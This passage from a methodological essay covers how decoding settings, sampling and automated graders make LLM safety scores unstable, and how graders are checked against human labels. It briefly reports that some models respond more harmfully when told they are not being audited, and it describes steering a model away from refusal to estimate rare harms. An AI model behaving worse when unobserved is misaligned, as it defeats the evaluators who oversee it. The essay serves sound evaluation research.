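| 1.5 | 12% | 36% | 57% | 35% |

The model tends to refuse items A and B and to comply with item C, so lowering the temperature strengthens both tendencies. The average stays between 28% and 35% throughout.

Top-p cuts off the least probable tokens. With top-p at 0.95, "Sorry" alone reaches the threshold on item A, so the sampler never picks "Sure". The probabilities on items B and C don't change. Top-k, a related setting, keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

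The opening of a response often determines the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training had shifted the token probabilities of Llama and Gemma models much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Even a model without safety training looks safe once its response starts with "I cannot", because ordinary text that starts that way rarely goes on to give the requested instructions. According to earlier work cited in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), the first sign of a refusal usually comes within the first 20 tokens.

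A single token sampled near the start of a response can decide its label, but doesn't always. Beyer and colleagues note that a model can open with the words an attacker wanted and still continue safely. Reasoning models also generate a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, so random sampling can change the outcome at many more points before the visible reply begins.

### Why borderline items matter most

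In the 400-prompt test, all of the within-item variance comes from the 40 items that the model complies with half the time.

Real models rarely refuse with complete certainty. If the model had a 1% chance of complying with each of the 340 "never" items, the 40 borderline items would still produce about three quarters of the within-item variance. If that chance were 0.1%, they would produce 97%.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) found signs that agents using tools over long conversations fail repeatedly on some cases and rarely or never on others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of cases with one run each, and failed at least once in 11% of cases with ten runs each. If every case had carried the same 3% risk, ten runs would have produced a failure in 26% of them. The older GPT-4o failed in 23% of cases with one run and at least once in 51% with ten, compared with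 the 93% expected if every case had carried the same risk.

The probability that a model responds harmfully to an item depends on the item's exact wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them adversarial. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the paraphrase most likely to elicit one it was 19%. An item that a model appears to refuse reliably may therefore have paraphrases that the model sometimes answers harmfully.

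### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety*, published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measures this variation directly. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections (491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench), with no jailbreak text added, 20 times to each of four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The 20 runs used five random seeds at each of four temperatures, with top-p and top-k off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the resulting 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt counts as flipping if its labels are not all the same.

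| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The average flip rate across the four models rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The flips at temperature 0 come from the serving software and the grader, so the sampler can't have caused all the flips at higher temperatures.

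For most prompts, the labels varied little between responses. Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that carry the prompt's most common label. With five responses per prompt, the index averaged 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1. Over all 20 runs, between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, had an index below 0.8.

The unstable prompts were mostly about copyright. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 requests for copyrighted material, of which 89.3% fell below 0.8. The share below 0.8 was 22% for hacking prompts and zero for the 15 prompts about self-harm. The models complied with 45.9% of the copyright requests, close to the 50% rate at which variance is greatest.

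The concentration is plausible, but the exact figures are doubtful. Larsen doesn't say which model or grader produced them. Copyright, hacking and misinformation together would contain about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total reported for any model is about 125, so either the categories overlap or the numbers come from different analyses. If the pattern holds, much of the instability in this test comes from requests for song lyrics and book passages, which few people think of when they worry about dangerous models.

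Larsen also reports that, within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This is nearly a mathematical necessity, because when a model refuses most requests, the prompts it complies with more often are also nearer to 50% compliance, where outcomes vary most.

Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance, such as an answer full of warnings. Merging the three labels into two lowered the average flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. More than half of the flipping prompts therefore never switched into or out of full compliance. The 11.4% rate is the relevant one for an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model fully complied.

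Larsen checked how often the label of a single Llama 3.1 8B response matched the majority label of the five responses at the same temperature. A larger Llama model labelled the responses for this check.

| Temperature | Single response | Majority of three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate the reliability of a single response, because that response is one of the five that form the majority. On an item where the model complies exactly half the time, a response would match the majority 69% of the time, even though it predicts a new response no better than chance.

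Majority voting is also the wrong way to estimate a harm rate. An item with 30% compliance usually has "refusal" as its majority label, so the vote discards most of its risk. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0 and at least three at higher temperatures, which is reasonable for finding each prompt's usual label. For an average harm rate, the number of responses should depend on the within-item variance.

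### What a flip rate measures

A flip rate is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the number of draws. An item with compliance probability $p$ shows at least one flip in $n$ independent responses with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Compliance probability | Variance | Flips in 2 draws | Flips in 5 draws | Flips in 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 10% | 23% | 64% |
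| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 94% | nearly 100% |

With 20 draws, the 5% item is almost two thirds as likely to flip as the 50% item, although it has less than a fifth of the variance. With enough draws, any item whose probability isn't exactly zero or one will flip. Larsen's 23.6% for Llama at temperature 1 and 27.3% over all runs aren't shares of the score's variance, and they can't be compared directly because the first uses five responses per prompt and the second uses 20.

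The two-draw column is an exception because the chance that two responses disagree is $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice the variance. An evaluator with two runs can therefore estimate the within-item variance by halving the share of items whose labels changed. With more than two runs, the evaluator can halve the average disagreement rate over all pairs of runs. Larsen's data would allow this calculation, and the result would be more useful than the flip rate.

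Flips also tend to cancel. In the 400-prompt test, two runs would disagree on about 20 items (5%). Some would change from refusal to compliance and others from compliance to refusal, so the harm rate would typically move by only about 1.1 percentage points. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for requests disguised with unusual characters. Between runs with greedy decoding, 1.0% to 4.3% of the labels changed, but the changes nearly cancelled in the average.

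Label flips that all go in one direction can indicate a real difference rather than random variation. When Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the same 100 disguised requests, the two models got different labels on seven, all in the same direction. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all seven would go the same way less than 2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which can also show whether a change of temperature has shifted the harm rate or only changed which requests get a harmful label.

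*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises measures of answer-switching because they don't give the number of incidents to expect. If a thousand users send the 5% item, about 50 will get a harmful response, compared with about 500 for the 50% item. Over 20 draws, both items would probably appear in a report as "flipped".

### A change in the average or a change in the spread

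Decoding settings can change the average harm rate, the spread of the items' probabilities, or both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Comparison requires valid measurement* by repeating an experiment that had seemed to show that some decoding settings make models much more vulnerable. They sent 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, collected 49 responses per prompt at each setting, and then added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.

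For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chances for individual prompts changed much more. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to produce harm, while others went from practically zero to a small probability. The earlier experiment had counted a prompt as broken if any of 392 responses succeeded, and that kind of score rises quickly when prompts gain even a small chance of success. The average rose more clearly for the 7-billion-parameter version, so the flat result doesn't hold even across one model family.

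The total variance of a single yes/no harm label depends only on the average harm rate. At a rate of 20%, it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If a change in temperature leaves that rate the same, it changes how the variance is split between and within items, but not the total. With greedy decoding, ideally, each item's probability of a harmful label is zero or one, so all the variance is between items. At higher temperatures, some of it is within items.

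This is why the stability of greedy scores is misleading. Suppose that greedy decoding turns half of the 40 borderline items in the 400-prompt test into steady compliance and half into steady refusal. The harm rate is still 10%, and every rerun gives the same score. But as an estimate of the rate for harmful requests in general, it has a standard error of 1.5 points, the same as with one response per item at temperature 1. Sampling more responses per item would reduce that error at temperature 1, but not with greedy decoding, because the responses to each item would be identical.

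The average harm rate changes with temperature when the model's compliance rates on most borderline items are on the same side of 50%. If the model complied with each of the 40 borderline items 30% of the time, the harm rate would be 8% at temperature 1 and 5% with greedy decoding. Safety-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so their harm rates probably rise with temperature more often than they fall.

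The published measurements mostly agree, with exceptions:

- *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The attack success rate rose with temperature for most models, and the harmful answers often became more specific. Some models were far more sensitive than others.
- *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two small reasoning models trained with its own defence. Harm rates generally rose with temperature, and on the WildJailbreak benchmark they rose sharply above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects in the same direction.
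- In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 46% to 56% of trials at five temperatures from 0 to 1, with no detectable trend.
- Larsen's four models had their lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone.

The GPT-5.4 paper concludes that a stage that temperature barely affects determines whether the model complies. The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. With 50 trials per temperature, each rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. At a success rate near 50%, increases on some items are also most likely to offset decreases on others. Only sampling each item repeatedly could show whether its success probability changed.

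### Greedy or sampled evaluation

The main objection to greedy decoding is that it hides risks that users will encounter. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a prompt with a 1% to 10% chance of a harmful response can get a greedy risk score of zero. It also compares prompts that tell the model it is being audited with prompts that promise it is not, and reports that the difference in harm is often much larger among the rarer responses than in the most likely one. A greedy test could therefore miss a model that behaves worse when unobserved.

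Angell and colleagues provide the most extensive data on such rare responses. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them over 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The ranking of models also changed, with Llama 3.1 8B giving harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

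The comparison is uneven because it sets one greedy response against 10,000 sampled ones. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful response each time has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples, yet it adds almost nothing to the average harm rate. The data show that greedy decoding misses rare harmful responses, but not how far a greedy score differs from the average at temperature 1, which an evaluator needs to know to choose between the two settings.

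Rare responses still matter at scale. As Angell and colleagues calculate, a one-in-a-million chance of harm produces about one harmful response a day if the model gets a million such requests. To measure such small probabilities without huge samples, they use *importance sampling*. They first build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusal. They draw responses $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from this unsafe version and estimate the original model's harm probability as

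$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the grader labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio gives little weight to responses that the original model would almost never produce. On their benchmarks, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on models that don't reason before answering.

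The argument for greedy decoding is that it makes results easier to compare. Two laboratories that use it don't have to agree on a temperature, a top-p value or a number of repetitions, and each item needs only one response. Larsen's 98.7% agreement at temperature 0 seems to support this argument, and researchers comparing a new defence with older greedy results have little choice but to include a greedy run.

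But the 98.7% measures only agreement among greedy responses, not how well they predict what users get. Greedy outputs aren't fully repeatable either. Google Cloud's documentation page *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic". The better headline figure is therefore an average of several responses per item at the settings users get, with a greedy score beside it where comparison with older results requires one.

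### Response length

The maximum response length (Larsen's was 512 tokens) is also a decoding setting that can change the label. If a response is cut off too early, the grader may see a harmless introduction and miss the instructions that would have followed, or miss a refusal that would have come after an apparently helpful start.

Beyer and colleagues report that the field has no standard for response length. Some researchers make the model generate a fixed number of tokens, while others fix the number that the grader reads. Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish and grading the full response, because this is closest to ordinary use.

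Response length can affect scores through the grader as well as through the model's behaviour. Earlier work found that measured attack success falls as the tested model produces more tokens, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that graders may make different errors on longer responses. An evaluator can test this by cutting stored responses at several lengths and grading each version. Any change in the harm rate then comes from the text given to the grader, because the model has generated nothing new.

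### Models without a temperature setting

For many recent models, evaluators can no longer choose between greedy and sampled decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that setting temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, noted that Claude Sonnet 5 had also dropped all three settings.

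OpenAI's reasoning models have similar restrictions, according to users on the company's developer forum. According to a table in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 received an error message saying that the model supports only the default of 1.

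Turning reasoning off restores control of the temperature, but the evaluation then tests a different configuration from the one most users of a reasoning model want. Some models don't allow this at all. For example, users can't disable thinking on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's notes.

Few studies have measured how much safety labels vary on these services. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested reasoning, and Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes blocked its questions. It reports single-run reproducibility of at least 86% for its Claude results. The service rejected any temperature setting, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of random sampling from that of unannounced changes on Anthropic's servers.

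Even when a model has a temperature setting, lowering it to 0 doesn't guarantee stable refusals. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked commercial models to score a pseudo-scientific statement, a harmless request that some of them treated as borderline. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of tests and 3 of 20 in a later round, and its behaviour was inconsistent even at temperature 0. With so few runs, the first result is compatible with a true refusal rate between 12% and 54%.

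When the provider fixes the decoding settings, the evaluator can't measure the sampler's contribution separately, only the model's randomness at the default settings. This still requires repeated responses to each item. It helps to collect them within a short period and run the full set of prompts again some weeks later. If the average changed by more than sampling could explain, that would suggest the provider had updated the service.

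## Graders that disagree with themselves and with one another

Some of the flips in *The Instability of Safety* came from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than the tested models, because it sometimes gave identical responses different labels.

Graders also add variation to a safety score when one is stricter than another overall, or when two are equally strict on average but disagree about which responses are harmful.

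Repeated calls reduce only a grader's inconsistency with itself. If a grader labels a response harmful on 70% of calls, ten calls will probably identify its usual label, but they can't show that another grader would label the same response harmless almost every time. To address a difference in strictness or disagreement about particular responses, the evaluator has to change the grader or use a panel. Adding test items averages out scattered disagreements but not a difference in strictness.

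### Repeated calls to one grader

Larsen measured inconsistency by comparing the labels given to byte-identical responses, so any difference had to come from the grader. Across all temperatures, Haiku gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical responses to 643 of the 876 prompts, and the grader, Haiku, gave the identical responses different labels for one of those prompts. Qwen gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, and Haiku's labels differed for nine of them. The grader alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0.

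That is a lower bound because the check covers only prompts whose five responses match exactly. The text varied on the other 72 flipping prompts, so those flips could come from the new text, the grader or both. If Haiku gave mixed labels at the same rate (5.8%) on all 876 prompts, it would cause about 51 flips. This is a rough guess because exact repeats are often stock refusals, which are probably easier to label than most responses.

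The grader's temperature matters because the grader is also a language model that samples its output. Larsen set no temperature for Haiku, so it ran at the default of 1. At that setting, a grader that gives "refusal" a probability of 0.9 and "partial compliance" 0.1 will return different labels on 18% of pairs of calls. An evaluator who uses greedy decoding for the tested model but forgets to use it for the grader leaves a source of randomness in the test.

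Setting the grader to temperature 0 doesn't always make it consistent. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models judge which response was safer in each of 2,303 pairs, then repeated the test at temperature 0. Mixtral 8x7B gave the same verdicts both times, but GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. Most of the changes cancelled out, and no grader's overall win rates moved by more than 0.6 percentage points.

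A grader's inconsistency generally adds little error to an average harm rate. Suppose the grader in the 400-prompt test contradicted itself on 3.61% of pairs of calls. The variance of its label would be half that figure, so inconsistency alone would contribute a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. Averaging three calls per response would reduce this to 0.39 points.

On some tasks, graders are much less consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each grade the same texts three times with identical settings, on tasks unrelated to safety. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement.

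| Grader | Is the summary faithful to the article? | Which chatbot did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. Plain refusals are probably easier to label consistently, so these figures shouldn't be applied to safety tests.

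On the summary task, taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling makes graders less accurate, but their evidence for this is weak because the loss was between 0.2 and 0.7 points, which for each grader was no larger than the standard deviation between its runs.

### Agreement between two graders

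Larsen had a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table compares the second grader's labels (columns) with Haiku's (rows).

| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama: refusal | Llama: partial | Llama: full compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 27,933 | 197 | 6 | 28,136 |
| Partial | 1,580 | 1,842 | 532 | 3,954 |
| Full compliance | 940 | 558 | 1,417 | 2,915 |
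| Total | 30,453 | 2,597 | 1,955 | 35,005 |

The graders agreed on 89.1% of the responses, but they would be expected to agree on 71.2% even if each had assigned its labels at random, at the same rates. Chance agreement is this high because both labelled most responses as refusals. Llama used the refusal label 87.0% of the time and Haiku 80.4%, so by chance both would use it on the same response 69.9% of the time. The other two labels account for the rest of the expected agreement.

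Cohen's *kappa* is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the graders covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} = 0.62$$

Kappa doesn't show the direction of the disagreements, but the table does. Haiku chose the more severe label in 3,078 of the 3,813 disagreements (81%), so much of the problem is a difference in strictness. Its effect on the harm rate depends on how the evaluator counts partial compliance:

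| What counts as harmful | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Full or partial compliance | 13.0% | 19.6% |

The same stored responses therefore support any of four harm rates, and the highest is more than three times the lowest.

The table also shows disagreement about particular responses. Haiku alone found full compliance in 1,498 responses, and Llama alone found it in 538. The difference of 960 accounts for the 2.7-point gap in the harm rate, and the other disagreements cancel out. Each grader labelled each response only once, so some of the disagreements may be cases where Haiku would have given a different label a second time.

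The choice of grader also affects how stable the tested model appears. Over all 20 runs, Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 27.3% with Haiku as the grader and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B. When Larsen kept only the responses both graders agreed on, the average flip rate for the two tested models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as the amount of grader noise. Discarding disputed responses also removes answers that really were borderline, and it keeps any errors the graders share.

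Two graders can report the same harm rate without agreeing on which responses are harmful. Suppose each labels 20 of 400 responses harmful, a rate of 5%, but they never label the same response harmful. They still agree on 90% of the responses, but kappa is −0.05 because that is slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa and alpha can also make graders look worse than they are when nearly all the labels are the same. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade responses to requests for financial and similar advice. The graders agreed 99.8% of the time in English on whether a response was a refusal, but alpha was only 0.40. Almost no responses were refusals, so a few disagreements were enough to lower alpha. A full table of counts is more informative than either coefficient.

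### When the gap depends on the model

A difference in strictness between graders is fairly harmless in a comparison if it affects both sides equally. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much guardrails contribute to refusals, used two graders on the same stored responses. For one attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 79% in one condition to 32% in another when GPT-5 nano graded the responses, and from 68% to 21% when the stricter GPT-5 mini did. The stricter grader's rates are 11 points lower in both conditions, so the drop is 47 points with either grader.

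Beyer and colleagues found that the gap between graders isn't always so constant. They ran ten attacks against 25 models, using 300 HarmBench prompts, and compared two popular graders on 5,269,564 responses. One was HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. The other was the StrongREJECT grader, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B with a narrower definition of a successful attack.

StrongREJECT gave lower success rates throughout, as its definition would suggest, but the gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The gap also differed clearly among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, so fine-tuning a model can change how much two graders disagree about it. Some attack runs did not finish, but this matters less here than it would in a comparison of attacks, because both graders labelled the same responses.

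If the gap between two graders differs from model to model, it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a lenient grader gives model A a harm rate of 40% and model B 30%. If a stricter grader takes 10 points off both, B still looks safer. If it takes 20 points off A and 5 off B, the rates become 20% and 25%, and A looks safer. In general, the order reverses when A's reduction exceeds B's by more than the original difference between their rates.

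Changing the grader's instructions can also reverse the order of two models. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded responses from six models, including itself, under twelve versions of the instructions. Under one version, GLM-5 had a harm rate of 11.9% and Sonnet 8.3%. Under another, GLM-5 had 15.0% and Sonnet 16.8%. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under all twelve, so large differences between models can persist when the instructions change.

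### Instructions and partial compliance

The twelve versions shared one definition of harm. They differed in wording, in whether the grader assessed each claim separately or the response as a whole, and in whether the instructions described the grader as an expert. Wording mattered more than either of the other two choices. The gap between the highest and lowest harm rates averaged 13.4 points across all twelve versions, and up to 10.8 points among versions that differed only in surface wording. Two randomly chosen versions would usually differ by less.

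The wording of the instructions can also make one grading model look stricter than another. In a supplementary test, the average harm rate was 14.2% with GLM-5 as the grader, 8.6% with MiniMax M2 and 7.9% with Sonnet, but each used different versions of the instructions. In the main test, Sonnet's average was 17.0% with GLM-5's versions and 11.6% with MiniMax M2's. Sonnet therefore appears to be the strictest of the three, although it looked the most lenient in the supplementary test.

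*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders with policies that departed from the usual idea of safety, for example by declaring sexual content acceptable. The graders mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training, even though accidental rewording can matter a great deal. One likely explanation for the contrast is that small changes in wording affect borderline responses, while training has fixed the labels of clear cases. If so, evaluators can't rely on rewriting the instructions to fix a grader whose idea of harm differs from theirs.

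Graders often disagree about partial compliance. *0%, 45%, or 99%* extended its comparison to four graders and found that they disagreed on responses that rebuilt the runnable structure of an attack but left out the harmful content. All four agreed on the direction of the main effect but gave different success rates. Grading instructions that state how to label such responses at least make that choice explicit.

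### Harm category and language

Copyright is especially difficult to grade. Across the twelve versions of Sonnet's instructions, the harm rate for copyright prompts varied by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 for misinformation, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench, so this variation alone could move the overall score by about ten points. It also casts some doubt on Larsen's finding that models are least stable on copyright requests, since part of that instability may come from the grader.

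Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared how well the six graders agreed on whether responses were safe for two groups of topics: overt harms, such as violence, and advice in regulated fields or automated decisions about people. Alpha was 0.60 for overt harms in English and −0.04 for the other group. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other graders mostly accepted it. Calling any of these graders more times wouldn't settle that difference, because it concerns what "safe" means.

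The pattern held after translation into five other languages, but agreement on overt harms was lower in some of them, with an alpha of 0.42 in Telugu. Individual graders also changed their labels between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one English response safe but labelled its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English version also lacked. Google Translate produced the translations, so translation errors may explain some of the other changes.

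### Surface style and the limits of panels

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether graders respond to features unrelated to safety. They added an apologetic opening to a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked the graders which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version more often than the original, by 97 percentage points, while Command R chose the original more often, by 49 points.

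In a more realistic test with responses from two different models, adding the apology to one model's responses shifted its win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the two responses shifted it by up to 29 points, while making a response longer without changing its meaning had little effect. All 11 graders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. If they share the bias towards apologies, a model that apologises before complying will look safer than an equally harmful model that doesn't. This is one way a grader's bias can depend on the tested model.

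A panel reduces such biases only if its members are biased in different directions. Nine of the 11 graders favoured the apology, so a panel chosen at random would probably favour it too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore built a panel of three graders, chosen partly for their opposing biases. It was more robust than most single graders and better than panels of all the large or all the small models. The apology and the order of the responses still affected its verdicts.

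Evaluators can also learn from a panel's disagreements, which a majority vote hides. If one member rejects all financial advice and five accept it, the vote discards the stricter policy.

### Graders that refuse to grade

A grader for a safety test has to read dangerous requests, and its provider's safety system may stop it from answering. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) found that Claude refused to score two of the six safety items in a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, whatever the tested model had written. The average therefore covered only four items, and nothing in the report showed this. The same refusals affected all eight of the project's earlier sets of results. Anthropic's interface returns these refusals as normal replies rather than errors, so they are easy to miss.

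Leaving out the responses a grader refuses to label can change the score as well as the sample size, because those responses are unlikely to be typical. Suppose the grader in the 400-prompt test refuses to label responses to the 20 prompts with which the model always complies. About 20 harmful responses remain among the other 380, so the measured harm rate is 5.3% instead of 10%.

Researchers handle missing labels in different ways:

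- *BELLS-O* (2026), which tests systems that supervise other models, counts a provider's block as a verdict of "harmful". It excludes written refusals and unreadable replies, but reports how many there were.
- *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether graders change their labels when someone paraphrases their instructions, leaves out refusals because the grader never gave a verdict. It counts unreadable replies as disagreements.
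- *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* dropped the 4.6% of replies that its software couldn't read, and found that other ways of handling them didn't change its main conclusions.
- *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained with rewards for misbehaviour, sent the blocked responses to a second grader. This barely changed the rates and didn't change any comparison between models.

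Counting a block as harmful makes sense when the system under test is supposed to flag dangerous content, but it works poorly for grading responses, because the block may be a reaction to the user's request. In the Portuguese test, this rule would have marked every model as harmful on two items, even a model that refused perfectly.

A second grader is usually the better solution, although the score then mixes two standards of strictness. Before using one, the evaluator has to detect the refusals. *JudgeSense* notes that Anthropic marks them as "refusal", services that follow OpenAI's format use "content_filter", and Google uses labels such as "SAFETY". Software that recognises only one of these formats will report no refusals from models that use the others.

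If some labels are missing, the evaluator can calculate the harm rate twice, counting all the unlabeled responses first as harmless and then as harmful. In the 400-prompt example, this gives a range of 5% to 10%, which includes the true rate. A reader given only the 5.3% figure couldn't tell that the grader skipped the 20 worst responses.

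## Checking graders against human labels and correcting the score

When two graders disagree, an evaluator can find out which one is right by asking people to label some of the same responses. Comparing a grader's labels with the human labels gives the grader's error rates, which the evaluator can use to estimate the harm rate people would have found if they had labeled every response.

### How an adjudication study works

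In an adjudication study, people independently label a sample of responses, then settle their disagreements. The final labels serve as a reference for checking the grader.

*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, checks its grader against human labels on 500 responses. The annotators couldn't see which model had produced a response, whether the defence was on, or how the grader had labelled it. Annotators who see the grader's label may adopt it, and those who know the defence was on may expect a safe answer.

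| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader labels harmful, here 183 of 186, or 98.4%. *Specificity* is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmless, here 271 of 314, or 86.3%. The overall agreement of 90.8% does not show the difference between the two.

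*SARSteer* calls its attack success rates upper bounds because false alarms outnumbered misses by 14 to 1. With these error rates, the grader would overstate any true harm rate below about 89% and understate any rate above it. This is because false alarms can only come from harmless responses, so they become rarer as the harm rate rises.

It is easy to calculate a grader's error rates with the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of temporal and linguistic weaknesses in language models, reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. These are 26 misses and 10 false alarms, each divided by all 270 responses. The reported precision implies that about 194 of the responses were harmful and 76 harmless, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. The paper concludes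 that the grader is rarely too strict and that the measured attack success rates are lower bounds. With the right denominators, they are lower bounds only when the true rate is above about 50%.

The evaluator also has to decide which responses people should label. A simple random sample is the safest choice, but it contains few harmful responses if harm is rare. A common alternative is to label a larger share of the responses that the grader flagged, then weight the results for flagged and unflagged responses by each group's share of the full set.

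This works only if people also label some unflagged responses. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 responses are harmful and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 900 harmful responses and 450 harmless ones, which leaves 100 harmful responses among the 8,650 it doesn't flag. If people label 300 of those and find three harmful ones, the estimated number of misses is 86, but the 95% interval runs from about 18 to 250. The grader's sensitivity could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. Measuring missed harm precisely takes many more labels, which is probably why many studies don't measure it.

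### Disagreement between people

Human labels aren't perfect either. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a kappa of 0.69, not much higher than the 0.62 between the two automated graders in Larsen's study.

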